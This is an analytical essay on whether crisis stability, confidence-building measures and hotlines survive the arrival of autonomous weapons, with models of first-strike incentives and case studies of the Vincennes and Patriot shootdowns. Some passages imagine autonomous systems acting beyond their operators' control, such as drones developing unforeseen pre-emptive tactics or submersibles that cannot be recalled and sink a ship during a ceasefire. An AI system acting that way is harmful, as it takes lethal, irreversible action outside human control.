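# Crisis stability and autonomous weapons: can restraint and de-escalation survive wartime pressure?

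## What is crisis stability, and what is meant to protect it?

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis would gain enough from attacking first to want to do so. Strategists developed the idea for nuclear missiles during the Cold War, but it applies to any two rivals whose forces can badly hurt each other at short notice. States try to preserve it through self-imposed military limits, agreed rules of behaviour and communication channels. They designed most of these safeguards for crewed ships and aircraft, but many of the forces that now face each other are uncrewed, and some of their weapons can select their own targets.

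Suppose two fleets are in a strait that both governments claim. Each has a few crewed warships and several dozen uncrewed boats, some with only cameras and radar, others with missiles. One of the boats stops transmitting, and its last pictures show a flash from the direction of the other fleet. Nobody has died, but the government that lost the boat has to work out whether an officer ordered the shot or software on a rival vessel took the boat for a threat and fired, and whether more shots are coming. The other government may know little more about what its own vessel did, and it has to guess whether its rival will accept the loss of a machine or retaliate.

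Governments are building forces of this kind. Two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, Vincent (2026) reported on the plans for it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. CNAS, a Washington think tank, studied American and Chinese uncrewed forces in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). It judged that an air or sea incident between the two countries is most likely in waters near China, where they would probably disagree about what had caused it.

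### Fear of the other side's first blow

Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, traces the theory to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling's argument starts with weapons that can destroy a rival's weapons before the rival uses them. These create a first-strike advantage, meaning that a side is better off if it attacks first than if its rival does. Even a government that doesn't want war then has a reason to attack if it suspects its rival is about to, and the rival, knowing this, has reason to suspect an attack too. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

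Acton defines crisis stability narrowly. A crisis is stable if fear of an imminent nuclear attack gives neither side a real or perceived reason to launch its own weapons first. Perception matters because a government that wrongly believes its fleet is about to be attacked feels the same pressure as one that is right. The same logic applies to conventional weapons, though the stakes are usually lower. Acton also considers some conventional weapons when assessing nuclear stability, because precise conventional missiles might destroy nuclear forces before they can be launched.

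Cold War analysts spent much of their effort on hardware, such as how well missile silos could withstand an attack and how accurate the missiles aimed at them were. Acton calls this part of the problem first-strike stability and treats it as necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability. Emotion, bad advice and poor communication also affect a decision to attack, but they got less attention, partly because they were hard to quantify. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, points out that routine military preparations for a possible war can also interfere with leaders' political efforts to avoid it.

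Critics have long complained that the idea of crisis stability treats war as a misunderstanding, when states mostly fight over politics. Acton agrees that political conflict brings states to the brink of war, but he doesn't think this undermines the idea, which concerns only the danger that, once there, each might attack because it fears the other will. That seems right, but it limits what any safeguard can achieve, because the theory doesn't cover a government that has decided on war for its own reasons.

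A related idea is arms-race stability, which in its usual nuclear sense means that neither side has an incentive to build up its forces. Acton sees the two as the same problem on different timescales. A state that fears a first strike can fire within minutes, raise its alert level within hours or days, move existing weapons over months, or build new ones over years. Crisis stability has failed if the government that lost its boat attacks the rival fleet that morning because it expects an attack itself. If it orders five hundred more boats for the same reason, arms-race stability has failed, but there is still time for talks.

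### Three ways to escalate

Escalation is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. States sometimes escalate without meaning to. Analysts often picture escalation as a ladder, with each step more violent or wider in scope than the last, which can wrongly suggest that every step is deliberate.

Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly widens or intensifies a war, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to cripple the British economy. Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts intentionally but does not foresee how its rival will respond. CNAS gives the example of the German march through Belgium in 1914, which Germany ordered without anticipating that Britain would treat it as cause for war. Escalation is accidental when it follows from an act nobody intended. In August 1940, German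 bombers hit London by mistake, and Britain raided Berlin the following night. The exchange contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities systematically.

The loss of the boat in the strait could begin any of the three. An admiral may have ordered the shot as a deliberate escalation. Or the admiral may have thought that sinking an empty boat was a mild warning, while the other government considers it an attack on its navy. Or a faulty classifier may have caused a weapon to fire at something it should have ignored. These look alike from the outside, at least for the first few hours.

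Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation call for different remedies. Threats of retaliation can deter deliberate escalation, but they don't stop a side from escalating without realising it. To avoid that, each side needs to know beforehand what the other would regard as serious. Accidents need better engineering and a fast, believable explanation afterwards.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

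An uncrewed system is a vehicle or weapon with nobody aboard, whether it is controlled by a remote pilot or its own software. An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. A crewed warship can carry one. A boat that crosses an ocean by itself but cannot fire until somebody ashore approves the shot is uncrewed and navigates autonomously, but it is not an autonomous weapon.

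Specialists sort weapons by what a person does in each attack. With a person "in the loop", the weapon cannot fire until someone approves that particular attack. With a person "on the loop", the weapon selects targets and fires unless a supervisor stops it, so the safeguard depends on the supervisor having enough time to intervene. If no person is involved in individual attacks, the last human decision is to switch the weapon on. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) describes a hypothetical naval blockade of this last kind, with uncrewed vessels locked in autonomous mode and programmed to attack any foreign craft that comes within a set distance.

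States have argued for years over how to define an autonomous weapon. A group of government experts has been drafting a definition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, the group's June 2026 draft covers weapons combined with technology able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. A United Nations transcript of the group's talks includes one interpretation of "select". If the people planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation, they have determined the group of targets themselves. If they name only a class, such as missile boats, and the system decides which ones to hit, the weapon still counts as autonomous. No treaty has adopted this wording. A conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate one because the United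 States and Russia opposed it, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

The larger difficulty for the two fleets is that neither can tell whether a boat it faces is remotely controlled or autonomous. CNAS lists this distinction among the things a rival cannot readily verify. The difference lies mostly in software, so two identical boats may behave quite differently, and the same boat's behavior may change from one hour to the next.

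Decision-support systems differ from all of these weapons because they gather information or recommend actions, and a commander or leader then decides. The Lieber Institute distinguishes the two by target selection, which an autonomous weapon performs and a decision-support system only informs. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would instead treat software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. That view has some merit, particularly where human approval has become a formality. But the older distinction is still useful for thinking about crises, because an autonomous weapon can start a war by firing a shot, while a decision-support system can start one by leading a minister to believe that a shot was the start of an invasion.

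### Doctrine, confidence-building measures and hotlines

A doctrinal constraint is a limit that a state sets in its own military policy or orders, such as a rule that a person must approve an attack. The main American text on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including remotely controlled armed platforms, and is meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. A state can adopt or change such a limit without anyone else's consent. CSIS notes that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

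Confidence-building measures, or CBMs, involve the rival. They are usually voluntary steps meant to lower the risk of a conflict that neither side wants. CNAS sorts them into four types:

- exchanging information, for example advance notice of a large exercise
- exchanging observers or allowing inspections, so that the other side can check what is going on
- agreeing "rules of the road" for forces that meet, as the American and Soviet navies did in the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972
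- limiting operations or readiness, as when European states agreed to restrict how often they would hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops

States accept some of these measures more readily than others. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, observes that multilateral talks have produced fewer measures of restraint than of openness or cooperation. This is unsurprising, since a state gives up less by telling a rival about an exercise than by cancelling it.

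CBMs are formally weaker than treaties. Favaro (2022), in *Strengthening the OSCE's Role in Strategic Stability*, calls formal treaties the "gold standard" because they are explicit and legally binding, but adds that they can take years to negotiate while the technology advances. CBMs can come before a treaty, support one or partly replace one. Puscas finds that long-standing voluntary practices still create an expectation of compliance, and that other governments have reacted sternly when a state abruptly abandoned one.

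A hotline is a standing communication link between rival governments or militaries for use in a crisis. Puscas counts hotlines among the CBMs, and formally they belong there, but a rule about safe distances mainly helps prevent incidents, while a hotline is for use after one has happened. In the strait, it would let one government tell the other that the shot was a malfunction and that it had ordered its remaining boats to hold fire. Such a message is a signal, an act or message meant to show a rival what one intends or how far one will go, and the rival still has to believe it.

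### The dispute over whether they hold

On one view, these tools work in calm periods but governments drop them when they matter. Rules are easy to keep while nobody has much to gain by breaking them, so years of compliance are weak evidence that governments will still comply when they do have something to gain. CNAS largely agrees, although its study recommends new CBMs for uncrewed forces. It expects that limits on lethal autonomy would probably be "swept aside under the pressure of large-scale combat", because each side would try to disrupt the other's communications, and a boat that needs a distant operator's approval to fire is of little use once it loses its link. CNAS also warns that a rule can backfire in a crisis, because the other side may treat a violation as grounds for escalating in return.

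Defenders respond that these tools shape behaviour even when states break them. India and China had agreements restricting military forces along their disputed border, and these did not prevent deadly clashes from 2020 onwards. But the troops fought with fists and clubs rather than firearms, and CNAS thinks the agreements may have kept deaths down. This is only one case, the effect is uncertain, and cooperation on the border kept deteriorating afterwards. Still, the right comparison is between what the soldiers did and what they would have done with no agreement. Defenders also argue that the tools can prevent crises from starting. If rules for everyday encounters mean fewer collisions and lost boats, governments will face fewer incidents like the one in the strait, whether or not they would follow the rules once shooting began.

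Hardly anyone claims that a CBM can stop a government bent on war, and few sceptics deny that rules make ordinary patrols safer. The two camps disagree mainly about the hours after the boat goes silent, when neither government has chosen war and each fears that the other has. Older cases are a weaker guide to those hours when the forces are uncrewed. Restraint on the Himalayan border depended on soldiers who could have used guns and didn't, whereas much of the restraint on an uncrewed boat would lie in its software and in orders written beforehand. The boat will not open fire out of anger, but a commander who wants the restraint gone may be able to remove it from a whole fleet without the other side noticing.

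## Does machine speed give each side more reason to strike first?

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), Schelling illustrated the reciprocal fear of surprise attack with a burglary. An armed householder goes downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot, and so on.

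Schelling asked whether two rational players could reason their way into war like this. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. He also gave each side a known chance of attacking by mistake or out of irrationality. When that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. At 80 per cent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. He found no middle state in which fear makes an attack somewhat more likely. If the known chance of attack is too low to make either side strike, both can see that, so neither has reason to fear anything beyond that known chance.

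The spiral appears only when Schelling stops assuming that the players calculate coolly, or when they rely on imperfect warning systems. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A side that grows more afraid will set its system to miss fewer attacks, which makes it more likely to attack over a false alarm. Its rival then faces a greater danger and adjusts its own system. Schelling called this "the rational, mechanical counterpart of our nervousness".

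Schelling was writing about radar and bombers, but the description fits an armed boat with a target classifier even better. Someone must choose how much evidence the software needs before it treats a contact as hostile. In a crisis, both fleets have a reason to require less evidence, and neither can see how much the other requires. Schelling wrote that two rivals might both gain from making their alert systems less sensitive, but would struggle to enforce an agreement because much depends on the criteria for future decisions and little on equipment that an inspector could see.

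### A threshold for striking first

A simpler model shows what a new weapon would have to change. Suppose that avoiding war costs a government 0, a war in which it strikes first costs F, and a war in which its rival strikes first costs S, with S greater than F. Let p be the chance that the rival attacks while the government waits. Striking costs F for certain. Waiting costs S with probability p and otherwise nothing, so its average cost is pS. Striking looks better when pS is greater than F, or

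p > F/S

With F at 60 and S at 100, the threshold is 0.6, so the government strikes first only if it puts the chance of attack above 60 per cent. If a new weapon lets the first striker disable far more of the enemy's fleet, and F falls to 30, the threshold drops to 0.3. War is still worse than peace, but a government that puts the chance of attack at 40 per cent would now strike instead of waiting.

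The rival is making the same calculation. Suppose each government has a 10 per cent chance of attacking through panic or error, plus four-fifths of whatever chance it sees of the other attacking, because it raises its alert level in response. The total rises from 10 per cent to 18, then 24, and passes 30 on the fourth round. If neither government attacked first, it would level off at 50. Two governments with a 60 per cent threshold for striking first would therefore stay at peace, but they would go to war if the threshold were 30 per cent. If each added only half of the chance it sees in the other, the total would level off at 20 per cent and neither would attack at either threshold.

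These numbers are invented, and the model is crude. It assumes, for example, that a side loses as much by striking first whether or not its rival was about to attack. But in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) applied the same comparison to the American and Soviet nuclear forces of the time. They weighed the losses from striking first against the possible losses from waiting, and found no undue instability. They also found that cutting the number of weapons alone would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapons and their basing mattered more than the totals.

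### Swarms and the value of the first blow

The most direct argument is that autonomy lowers F. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) expect swarms of small, cheap weapons to attack from many directions at once and overwhelm a defence. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 micro-drones called Perdix. Drones of that size could carry a few hundred grams of payload at most, so they would do little to a ship's hull, but they could damage antennas, sensors and air intakes, and a fleet without those can't fight well. Altmann and Sauer accept that neither low cost nor keeping soldiers out of danger is enough by itself to make a weapon more likely to be used. They think that both, combined with swarming, give a strong incentive to attack first.

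Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 showed that cheap drones can do serious damage to an unprepared target. Ukrainian operatives hid short-range drones in cargo trucks near the bases and launched them over Russia's mobile phone network. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* cites Ukrainian assessments that the attack destroyed at least ten strategic bombers and damaged 41 planes in all. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* puts the number of drones at 117. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Imposing Costs in the Indo-Pacific*, the attackers combined remote control with AI targeting software.

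The attack is good evidence that a small force can destroy very expensive weapons if it strikes first. It is weaker evidence about machine speed, since the surprise came mostly from the trucks. It also did not take place in a crisis in Schelling's sense, because the two countries had been at war for more than three years. CSIS adds that other large militaries are vulnerable to the same kind of attack, and that changes to organisation, training and legal authority would help reduce this vulnerability as much as new equipment would. A defender who makes those changes raises F again for the attacker.

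A sceptic can also answer that missiles already reward the first salvo. If a salvo can cripple a fleet in harbour, F is low even without drones. Writers at War on the Rocks argue that the Ukrainian operation, and a similar Israeli one against Iran, were so striking because they used short-range drones in place of long-range weapons. They expect great powers to be able to build conventional intercontinental missiles soon that are fairly cheap and precise enough to hit unhardened fixed targets. Altmann and Sauer partly agree, tracing the conventional threat to nuclear forces back to the precision weapons of the 1990s, but they expect autonomous weapons to intensify it. The sceptic's point seems strongest for airfields and harbours, whose positions are known. Uncrewed scouts could add more to a first strike on ships at sea, which move and have to be found.

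Uncrewed forces can also make a first strike less attractive. A navy with five hundred boats in dozens of harbours loses less to a surprise attack than one with five destroyers at one pier. If dispersal cuts S from 100 to 80 while F stays at 60, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.75. The rival's F also rises, because its first strike achieves less. Schelling made a similar point about limits on missile numbers, where what matters is how many missiles a side can expect to have left after the enemy strikes first.

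The 2026 war with Iran gives this reply some support. American forces hit 1,000 targets on the opening day, according to military figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* describes how Iran still retaliated with drones, which kept up pressure at relatively low cost and let it save its better missiles for selected targets. The heavy opening strikes had therefore failed to disarm Iran, although the prospect of retaliation hadn't prevented them.

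### Less time to find out

Speed mainly affects p. If a government has an hour after its boat goes silent, it can telephone the other side, check a second sensor, or wait to see whether anything else happens, and it may lower an alarming first estimate. If it has only a minute, it must act on that first estimate.

Burgess Laird's 2020 RAND commentary, *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, argues that a state facing weapons that decide at machine speed will fear a sudden and perhaps decisive attack, and will feel pressure to strike first rather than fight later from a much weaker position. It adds that once fighting starts, events at the front may move faster than political decisions, leaving little time to exchange signals or consider diplomatic ways out. CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* finds similar time pressure in Israel's 2025 attack on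 Iran, which combined hidden drones with long-range weapons, and concludes that such methods shrink the time for managing a crisis from hours or days to minutes.

Better surveillance might give leaders back some of that time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, point out that sensors already produce more data than human operators can absorb. Software that sorts the data could show leaders that no attack is under way, and a rival who knows he is being watched has less hope of surprise. In the model, p falls on both sides. This is a serious argument, but it depends on what a military does with the time it gains. Vision of Humanity describes the American system in the Iran war as a way to compress targeting decisions from days into seconds, and US forces used the time they gained to strike faster. Horowitz and colleagues also warn that automation that gives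 one side more time may be harmful once both sides use it to react at machine speed.

In Ukraine, attacks on command links also give both sides a reason to replace the radio link with onboard guidance. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites one account that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones there fail because jamming blocks the radio signal or the target is out of its range. By late 2025, some Ukrainian drones could pursue and hit a target without further human involvement once they had locked on to it. These drones did not choose their own targets, though drone makers on both sides were experimenting with weapons that do.

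In a crisis, a fleet that depends on its communication links is vulnerable to a first strike, as a missile in a soft silo is. If the rival can cut the links in the first minutes, S is high, and the fleet's commander has a reason to attack while he can still control the boats. Giving the boats authority to fight on their own lowers S, because a jammed boat can still fight, and the commander has less to fear from being struck first. But the boats may then fire without anyone deciding that they should. The rival has to include that possibility in its own estimate of p, which makes it more afraid of being struck first.

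Competition makes it hard for states to limit the lethal authority they delegate to machines. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He conceded that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force it to reconsider. But Altmann and Sauer note that commanders have a selfish reason to keep people in the decision chain, because autonomous weapons that malfunction at high speed may kill their own side's troops.

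### Flash wars

In a "flash war", two automated forces react to each other and escalate before any person can step in. Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe crisis in which swarms face each other at close range. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, by evading or perhaps by firing before it loses the chance. A malfunction, a sudden turn or sun glint that looks like a rocket flame could lead one swarm to fire, and the other would then detect real shots and fire back. Neither military can test beforehand how the swarms would interact, because neither has the other's software.

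Such loops have already happened in markets. In April 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. High-speed automated trading played an essential part in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed until circuit breakers suspended trading.

Altmann and Sauer stress that runaway interactions between automated systems would be harder to stop in war than on a stock exchange. Exchanges have authorities that set the rules and can halt trading for everybody. No such authority stands above two rival states, so each would have to stop its own forces while the other's might still be shooting. The damage would also be harder to reverse, because an exchange can cancel a bad trade but a state can't undo the sinking of a ship.

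Another difference makes the military case less alarming. Prices can fall as fast as computers can trade, but boats have to cross water and launchers run out of missiles. Two swarms in a strait might destroy each other in minutes and still leave both governments with most of their forces and able to decide what to do next. A flash war on that scale would be more like a very bad incident than a full war. The harm would come from its effect on p, since each government would have just seen the other's weapons open fire and might have lost the sensors it needed to find out why.

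Leaders could also build such a loop on purpose. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which two states, to look tough in negotiations, program their border drones to attack whenever the other side crosses a red line. The scenario is fictional, but it follows the ordinary logic of threats, in which a side gains by showing that it can't back down. However, a state can't easily show its rival how its software is programmed. Horowitz and colleagues compare automated nuclear retaliation to a game of chicken in which one driver gives up the ability to steer but has no way of showing the other driver that he has done so.

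### States that fear for their nuclear weapons

Altmann and Sauer say that their escalation loop would not arise against an opponent who has no autonomous weapons. Laird's argument suggests that autonomous weapons on only one side can still be dangerous, for a different reason. He expected Russia to respond to American autonomous weapons mainly with nuclear and hypersonic weapons. In his example, set around 2030, Russia has invaded the Baltic states, and NATO sends swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO intends the attack as part of a conventional campaign, but Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same kinds of radars and command networks. Moscow may therefore see the attack as the start of an attempt to disarm it and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons while it can.

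Horowitz and colleagues argue more generally that the more a state fears for its ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike, the more risk it will accept from automation. Because an insecure state may be unable to retaliate if it misses a warning, it will tolerate more false alarms in exchange for faster warning, or hand launch authority to lower levels of command. They cite research suggesting that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about false alarms, while American officials have the opposite priority. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't reliably predict which countries will automate. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States itself might need an automated strategic response system.

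The Soviet Perimeter system shows that automation can also relieve the fear of a first strike. By the usual account, once someone had activated it in a crisis, it looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked for contact with the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set period, between 15 minutes and an hour, it passed launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Accounts of the details differ, and some former officials said that such a system never entered service. Former Soviet officers said it was meant to calm their own leaders, who would no longer have to "use or lose" their missiles on an ambiguous warning. In the model's terms, it lowered S, but it also risked giving a few officers the power to launch after a false reading.

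How much of this fear is justified depends on whether autonomous weapons could disarm a nuclear state, which Horowitz and colleagues doubt. To destroy a missile submarine, an attacker has to detect it, classify it, track it and bring a weapon within range while the defender jams, deceives and destroys the attacker's sensors. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, and they communicate slowly over short distances. The attacker would have to destroy the whole submarine fleet at nearly the same time, and a single surviving weapon could destroy a city. That keeps F very high for anyone contemplating such a strike. But a government that wrongly believes its submarines are exposed may still raise its alert level or delegate launch authority, and its rival will then have to decide whether those steps are precautions or preparations for an attack.

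## Why might one side misread machines it has never faced?

Suppose an uncrewed boat leaves its patrol line, heads straight for a rival destroyer for forty seconds and then turns away. An operator ashore may have ordered the run to frighten the crew, or the boat's software may use such runs to test how ships react. The boat may also have lost its radio link and started for home by the shortest route. The destroyer's crew would see the same thing in each case, and would have to decide what to do when the next boat comes at them.

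An officer watching a crewed boat can at least guess what its crew intends by imagining himself at the helm. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, observes that commanders can predict how their own soldiers will apply the rules for opening fire better than they can predict what an autonomous weapon will do. An opposing commander knows even less because he has seen neither the orders nor the software.

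### What an observer cannot see

Even if the destroyer's crew could tell that a boat was autonomous rather than remotely controlled, they wouldn't know what its programmers had told it to do when a ship comes close. It might stop, move away, hold its course or fire.

The boat's owner may not be certain either. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind released games of Go that its program AlphaGo had played against itself, and experts found the strategies utterly strange. Leys thinks autonomous weapons could surprise their commanders in the same way. One might fire first because of a glitch, or because its software had developed a pre-emptive tactic that nobody foresaw. A navy could forbid its boats to fire first, but they would still have to recognise correctly whether someone had fired at them.

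An outsider could also make a machine behave unexpectedly. Leys cites Michal Klincewicz's argument that any software complex enough to handle a chaotic battlefield will contain flaws that hackers can exploit. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, counts deliberate attacks on how an AI system learns or acts among the technology's main risks. Cutting a boat off from radio would protect it from some hacking, but then its commanders couldn't call it back.

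Leys illustrates these problems with an invented war. An American uncrewed aircraft classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and fires. The clash destroys both machines and their logs, so neither government can learn why its own system acted as it did, and each blames the other. Early in the fighting, the United States sends out autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese warship, then loses the satellites it needs to contact them. Two weeks later, during a ceasefire, one of them sinks a cruiser. American officials admit they cannot call the submersibles off, and China ends the talks. The American explanation is true, but it doesn't help because the remaining submersibles are still hunting Chinese warships.

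Doubt about a machine's behaviour can also calm a crisis. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet carrying politicians, and Moscow suggests that the targeting software malfunctioned. Nobody can check this, but the United States, which doesn't want to fight Russia over the incident, can use the possibility of an accident to press for inspections or a withdrawal of the batteries. A government looking for a way out can accept an unverified excuse, though one that already expects an attack probably won't. False claims of malfunction also make later true claims harder to believe.

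### How much a suspicious movement proves

Suppose the destroyer's captain thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that any approaching group of boats is attacking. He also knows that 90 per cent of real attacks begin with the boats spreading into a line. If a group then spreads into a line, how worried he should be also depends on how often boats do this for harmless reasons, such as searching an area or avoiding each other.

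Of 1,000 such encounters, 50 would be attacks, and 45 of those would begin with the line. The other 950 would be harmless. The table gives the results for three possible rates at which the line appears in harmless encounters.

| Share of harmless encounters with the line | Harmless encounters with the line | Attacks with the line | Chance that a line means an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 45 | 83% |
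| 10% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 30% | 285 | 45 | 14% |

A captain who has never faced these boats doesn't know which row applies. If he thinks the three rates are equally likely, he should put the chance of attack at about 26 per cent. But he may assume that the boats behave like others he has met, and that assumption could decide whether he fires. Under the thresholds in the earlier model of striking first, an 83 per cent chance of attack would justify firing even at a threshold of 60 per cent. A 32 per cent chance would justify it only at a threshold of 30 per cent, and a 14 per cent chance would not justify it at any of the thresholds.

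The captain's starting estimate also matters. If an intelligence warning raises it from 5 to 20 per cent, the chance of an attack rises from 32 to 69 per cent even in the middle row, although the boats have behaved no differently.

Two governments might also respond differently to the same estimate. Horowitz and colleagues cited research suggesting that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about false alarms. If so, a 32 per cent chance could look more urgent in Beijing than in Washington. This evidence is indirect and comes from a discussion of nuclear forces. In 2018 Leys knew of no comparative research into whether strategists in China, Russia or Israel think about autonomous weapons differently from Americans. He considered such insights invaluable. Without them, an American planner has to guess how a Chinese officer would interpret an American boat's actions.

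### The airliner that became a fighter

People misread their own side's machines too. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis, the ship's automated combat system, had collected accurate data. The airliner was climbing steadily inside its assigned air route and transmitting a civilian code. But the crew told the captain that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

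The error began with the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a query to an aircraft and reads the coded reply. An operator selected the airliner as it took off but left the equipment reading replies from the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. Unusual atmospheric conditions probably carried a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The reply contained a code that the navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and the operator announced an F-14. Another officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the airliner remained labeled as an F-14.

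In about the last minute, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing height, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of one story rejects or distorts data that don't fit it. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him.

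Three other crew members supported the claim that the aircraft was descending, though Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wasn't sure that they had reached that conclusion independently. In the middle row of the table, a captain who mistakes one report for two independent ones will estimate the chance of attack at 81 per cent instead of 32.

The software's calculations were sound, but its displays made mistakes easier. The large screens the captain watched could not show altitude in real time, and the IFF equipment did not automatically follow a selected aircraft. Training and organisation also contributed. The captain had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him. This left the team that tracked aircraft under an inexperienced coordinator who had learned on the job.

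The expectation of an attack seems to have mattered most. Intelligence had warned of one around the 4 July holiday, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and Iranian fighters had flown during a naval clash in April. A nearby American frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft as Vincennes, but its captain judged it no threat, partly because of precedent. The comparison is imperfect because Sides was not fighting the gunboats and the airliner was not heading straight for it.

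Because the military was investigating itself, its conclusions about blame deserve more caution than its data tapes. Crowe mainly blamed Iran, for letting the flight take off towards a battle. He doubted that the altitude error had determined the decision to fire, but General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal.

The first official American account was also wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had described a diving aircraft flying at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor. More than nine hours after the shootdown, the cruiser's written report still described a descending F-14. If Tehran had asked that afternoon what had happened, Washington could have given an honest but incorrect answer.

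### When the software was wrong

During the 2003 Iraq war, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system trusted its software when it was wrong. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traced part of the error to the software's criteria for identifying a missile. Its designers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and they were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The aircraft's IFF had also failed, apparently without a cockpit warning, and the battery lacked the codes for a second identification method. Much of the battery's communications equipment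 was still on its way from the United States. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had received little training in recognising false alarms.

The American investigation gave a narrower explanation than the British one. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board agreed that a working IFF would have prevented the shootdown, but it also criticised the missile criteria, the rules for opening fire and the training. The two allies differed even though they had shared evidence openly. Two rivals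 examining the loss of a boat would have less evidence in common and more reason to disagree.

In April 2003, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken his jet for an Iraqi missile. Requiring more people to approve a shot therefore offers limited protection if they all rely on the same faulty classification.

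Real missiles were also extremely rare compared with friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi missile attacks that Patriot engaged, amid about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software mistook only one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would produce about ten false alarms, roughly as many as there were real attacks. The board thought largely automatic operation was suited to a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to these conditions, and it recommended more human control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. A slower, more sceptical crew might not have shot down the Tornado, but it might also have failed to stop a missile.

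Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, traced the problem back much further. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and operators' training did not cover the warnings. The system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged a culture of trusting it without question. Crews became good at routines through practice, but got little practice in judging unusual cases. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

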